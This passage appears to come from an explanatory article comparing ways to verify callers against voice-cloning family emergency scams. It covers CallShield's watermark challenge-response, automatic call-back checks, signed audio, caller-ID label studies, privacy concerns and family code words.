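The response is the first 128 bits of HMAC(*K*, *N* ‖ *S*), where HMAC is a standard keyed hash and ‖ means joining two numbers end to end. Without *K*, a scammer has no practical way to compute the response. A recording of an earlier call doesn't help either, because every call has a new challenge.

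The process is slow because the watermark carries only 25 bits per second. Error correction expands the challenge and the response from 128 bits to 511 bits each, so sending both takes about 41 seconds. With the other messages and some built-in delays, a successful first attempt took 54.8 seconds. The average with retries was 63 seconds, and the slowest call took 106 seconds.

On clean recordings of phone conversations, 86 percent of first attempts succeeded. With up to three attempts, each with a stronger watermark than the last, success rose to 99.2 percent on clean audio and at least 95 percent under the distortions tested. The system never accepted a caller without the key. But these were simulations, and in the tests with retries the distortion affected only a fifth of the audio. The tests did not include a mobile codec, which would affect all of it.

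Many first attempts failed because the audio was silent or had too little detail to hold the watermark. This could be a particular problem in a family emergency, because the challenge needs about 20 seconds of the mother's own speech and she may say very little while she listens to someone sobbing.

Sharon Brightwell, the Florida woman who lost $15,000, could have been talking to the supposed lawyer before CallShield finished. A missing start signal would be a quicker warning, because a real one takes only about two seconds to send. The strength of that warning depends on the rest of the call. If one in 1,000 calls from someone claiming to be the daughter is fake, and the proof works on 95 percent of her real calls, a missing proof raises the chance of a fake only to about 2 percent. But if a demand for bail money has already made the mother think there's an even chance of fraud, a missing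 proof raises that chance to 95 percent.

CallShield checks for the key, not the voice, so a cloned voice played through the daughter's own phone would pass. A SIM swap alone would not get a caller through, because it moves her number to another phone but leaves the key behind. Rabhi and colleagues assume that nobody can take over a call in progress, and the system would not detect a takeover after the finish signal.

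### An automatic call back

Wang, Delavar and colleagues (2023), in *Spoofing Against Spoofing*, automated the commonly recommended step of calling the number back. Their system tests whether the caller can receive calls at the displayed number. It uses no signatures or certificates.

When the daughter calls, her phone indicates that it supports the check. Her mother's phone puts the call on hold before ringing. It then calls the displayed number, using a random four-digit number as its caller ID, and hangs up at once. The daughter's phone reads the four digits from the missed call and sends them back over the original call as keypad tones. If they match, the mother's phone rings and shows the number as verified. If a scammer has faked the daughter's number, the missed call goes to her phone, so he never sees the digits. His call still gets through, but as unverified.

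The check took an average of 4.7 seconds between internet phones, about 13 seconds between landlines and about 20 between mobile phones. Each average came from only 15 measurements, and much of the mobile delay was due to restrictions on what an Android app could do during a call. The mother wouldn't notice the delay, because her phone doesn't ring until the check is over. That is an advantage over CallShield, which can't start until she has answered.

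The fastest version depends on spoofing, since the mother's phone has to display a false number to send the digits. A network that blocked calls from invalid numbers might also block the check. The mother's phone could instead send the digits as tones, which took 5.7 seconds, but she might then have to pay for the call.

A scammer can still verify a number he has rented, because he can receive calls on it. Wang and colleagues also exclude attackers who can intercept calls, including through a SIM swap. The check would therefore stop a scammer from faking the daughter's number, but not from using a cloned voice on a line he controlled.

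### Signed recordings and microphones

The main open standard for signed provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software or a recording device signs a record of where a file came from, along with a fingerprint of the content. This could help a news organization verify a politician's recorded statement, but the record stays with the file and doesn't reach someone on a phone call. Phone compression would also change the sound enough that an exact fingerprint would no longer match.

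Researchers have tried to make the proof part of the audio. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* describes a way to embed a signed message in the sound so that anyone with the signer's public key can verify it offline. The method verified between 97.1 and 99.4 percent of 2,048 clips, some of them telephone speech, and took about three milliseconds to check a ten-second clip. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) uses fingerprints of short chunks of speech, so that individual parts of a recording can be verified with a public key.

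These methods could show that the holder of a particular key signed something, but not that the daughter spoke. *VoxAnchor* (2026) explains that when recorders sign sound as they capture it, a compromised one can accept forged audio and still give it a valid signature. A scammer might not even need to tamper with the device, since he could play a cloned voice from a loudspeaker into its microphone.

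*VoxAnchor* uses radar to check whether the vibrations of a speaker's throat match the sound. This could catch a cloned voice, as long as the radar is trustworthy. But it would accept a human impostor in a call center, because he really is speaking, and it might reject people who need a synthetic voice to speak.

To verify a call from her daughter, a mother would still need to know which key belonged to her daughter, because a scammer can also buy a phone that signs calls, and its signatures would be valid.

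### What people think the labels mean

A proof helps only if people interpret it correctly. *Characterizing User Comprehension in the STIR/SHAKEN Anti-Robocall Standard* (2021) surveyed 806 people about how phone companies should treat calls with different authentication results, and interviewed 20 people about warning designs. People had trouble understanding the results, so they reacted in ways the designers hadn't intended.

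Phones make this harder by displaying the same result in different ways. The FCC notes that a check mark may appear while the phone rings, during the call, only in the call log afterward, or not at all. A check mark that appears only in the log can't help someone decide whether to answer.

The best recent evidence on behavior comes from Munyaka, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *I used to live in Florida*. They gave 27 people an app that imitated incoming calls for two weeks. These are the results for five of the six designs:

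| Label on the call | Share answered |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| "Verified Caller ID" | 40% |
| "Unverified Caller" | 22% |
| "Potential Spam" | 13% |
| "Spam" | 9% |

The label "Verified Caller ID" made people noticeably more willing to answer, while "Unverified Caller" made almost no difference. This is a problem for a system that relies on people being wary of calls without proof. The sample was small and the calls were simulated, but an older test by the call-analytics company Hiya also found that an unverified label had only a modest effect. TransNexus' *ATIS report on framework to display verified caller ID* reports that 24 percent of Hiya's 400 subjects would answer a call labeled "Caller Not Verified", compared with 30 percent for a call showing only a number.

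People also read more into a verified label than it proves. In a study by Munyaka and colleagues, one participant answered a verified call from a stranger because it had a Florida area code and he used to live there. Another felt "extremely comfortable" answering a number with a Texas area code because their children lived there. A scammer with a rented local number could exploit this reaction.

In a separate survey of 143 people, 52 percent thought a call labeled "Verified Caller ID" was extremely unlikely to be spam, compared with 35 percent for an unlabeled call. Only 9 percent said they would answer a call marked "Spam", but 25 percent would if it also showed a name. The instructions asked people to imagine that they knew the callers, so the numbers may be too high for calls from strangers, but they fit a call from a supposed relative rather well.

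Learning the labels' accuracy rarely changed whether people said they would answer a call. This suggests a public information campaign would not easily fix the false confidence. A more specific label, such as "number verified, caller unknown", might help, but it would need testing.

### Privacy, anonymous callers and older phones

A signed call record can be harder to deny than an ordinary phone log if it leaks. Adei and colleagues warn that researchers have used call data alone to identify a person with multiple sclerosis and a woman seeking an abortion. Rich Call Data could add the caller's name, location and reason for calling.

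Brown and Grubbs raise the same objection to call signatures in *STIR/SHAKEN* and suggest deniable ones. A deniable signature convinces the recipient but can't prove anything to outsiders, usually because the recipient could have made it too. CallShield already works roughly this way. The mother and daughter share a key, so a recorded response doesn't prove to anyone else which of them produced it.

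Some callers have good reasons to hide their names. The FCC asks how its proposal should treat domestic violence shelters, people who dial \*67 to hide their number, and callers to crisis lines. Under the ATIS standard, a terminating provider must not show Rich Call Data if the caller has asked for privacy. This protects the caller's identity, but the call then looks like one from somebody who can't prove who they are. As more callers show names, people may become less willing to answer calls from a shelter. In a YouGov survey cited by Wang and colleagues, nearly 90 percent of people already didn't answer unknown numbers.

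The FCC also asks whether phone companies should check individual callers' names against government ID. Such checks would raise the same objections as its later customer-identification proposal. It also asks whether a generic label would be better for private calls, which seems sensible because people already know the names of family members who call them.

Most modern mobiles can probably show a verified name and logo, but many landline phones have no suitable screen. Wang and colleagues addressed this with a box that plugs into a landline and plays a spoken message when the person picks up. CallShield would need software on both phones, and a phone maker might have to build it in because apps often have little control over call audio.

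Spoken labels need separate testing. In the survey by Munyaka and colleagues, 26 percent of the 31 visually impaired participants said they would answer a call marked "Spam", compared with 4 percent of sighted participants. For Deaf people who call through a relay service, the FCC doesn't yet know whether the recipient sees the caller's details or the relay center's.

### Code words and calling back by hand

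Families can already do two of these checks without new technology. The FBI advises them to agree on a secret word, and Ofcom and the FTC advise people to hang up and call a number they know.

A code word is a simple version of CallShield's key. The daughter remembers it, so it works even if she calls from a police station or a stranger's phone, where CallShield would fail. But she has to say it aloud, so anyone who overhears it can use it later, whereas CallShield never sends the key itself. A family would need to change the word after using it and keep it out of text messages and social media.

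The table compares the methods in a scam where the caller uses a cloned voice to pose as the daughter, assuming she and her mother have set up each method beforehand.

| Method | He fakes her number | He calls from his own number | He has taken over her number | He plays the clone from her own phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified name | The number may fail the check, but the phone may still show her saved name | Shows his account's name or none | Passes | Passes |
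| CallShield | No proof | No proof | No proof | Passes |
| Automatic call back | Not verified | His own number is verified | Passes | Passes |
| Microphone that signs with her key | No proof | No proof | No proof | Passes, unless another check catches the clone |
| Code word | He doesn't know it | He doesn't know it | He doesn't know it | He doesn't know it |
| Hanging up and calling her | She can answer | She can answer | He may answer | He may answer |

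The code word does best here, but the table doesn't account for how people behave on the call. A frightened mother has to remember to ask for it, and a daughter who has really been in a crash might forget it. The scammer can say the daughter is too badly hurt to talk, or pass the phone to the lawyer, who has an excuse for not knowing the word. It is hard to find good evidence on how often families use code words successfully under this kind of pressure.

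Hanging up and calling the person directly requires only the right number, and it checks the story as well as the caller. Brightwell's daughter was free to text on her lunch break, so a call to her might have exposed the scam before Brightwell paid. Calling the daughter also works when a supposed lawyer has taken over the conversation, as long as the mother doesn't use a number he provides.

Unlike an automatic check, calling the daughter back requires the mother to doubt the first call enough to end it, and scammers work hard to prevent that. The daughter may also be unable to answer, which would seem to confirm that something is wrong. The mother can then try the daughter's workplace, partner or a friend. If she suspects that somebody has taken over her daughter's phone, she can ask for the code word when the call connects.
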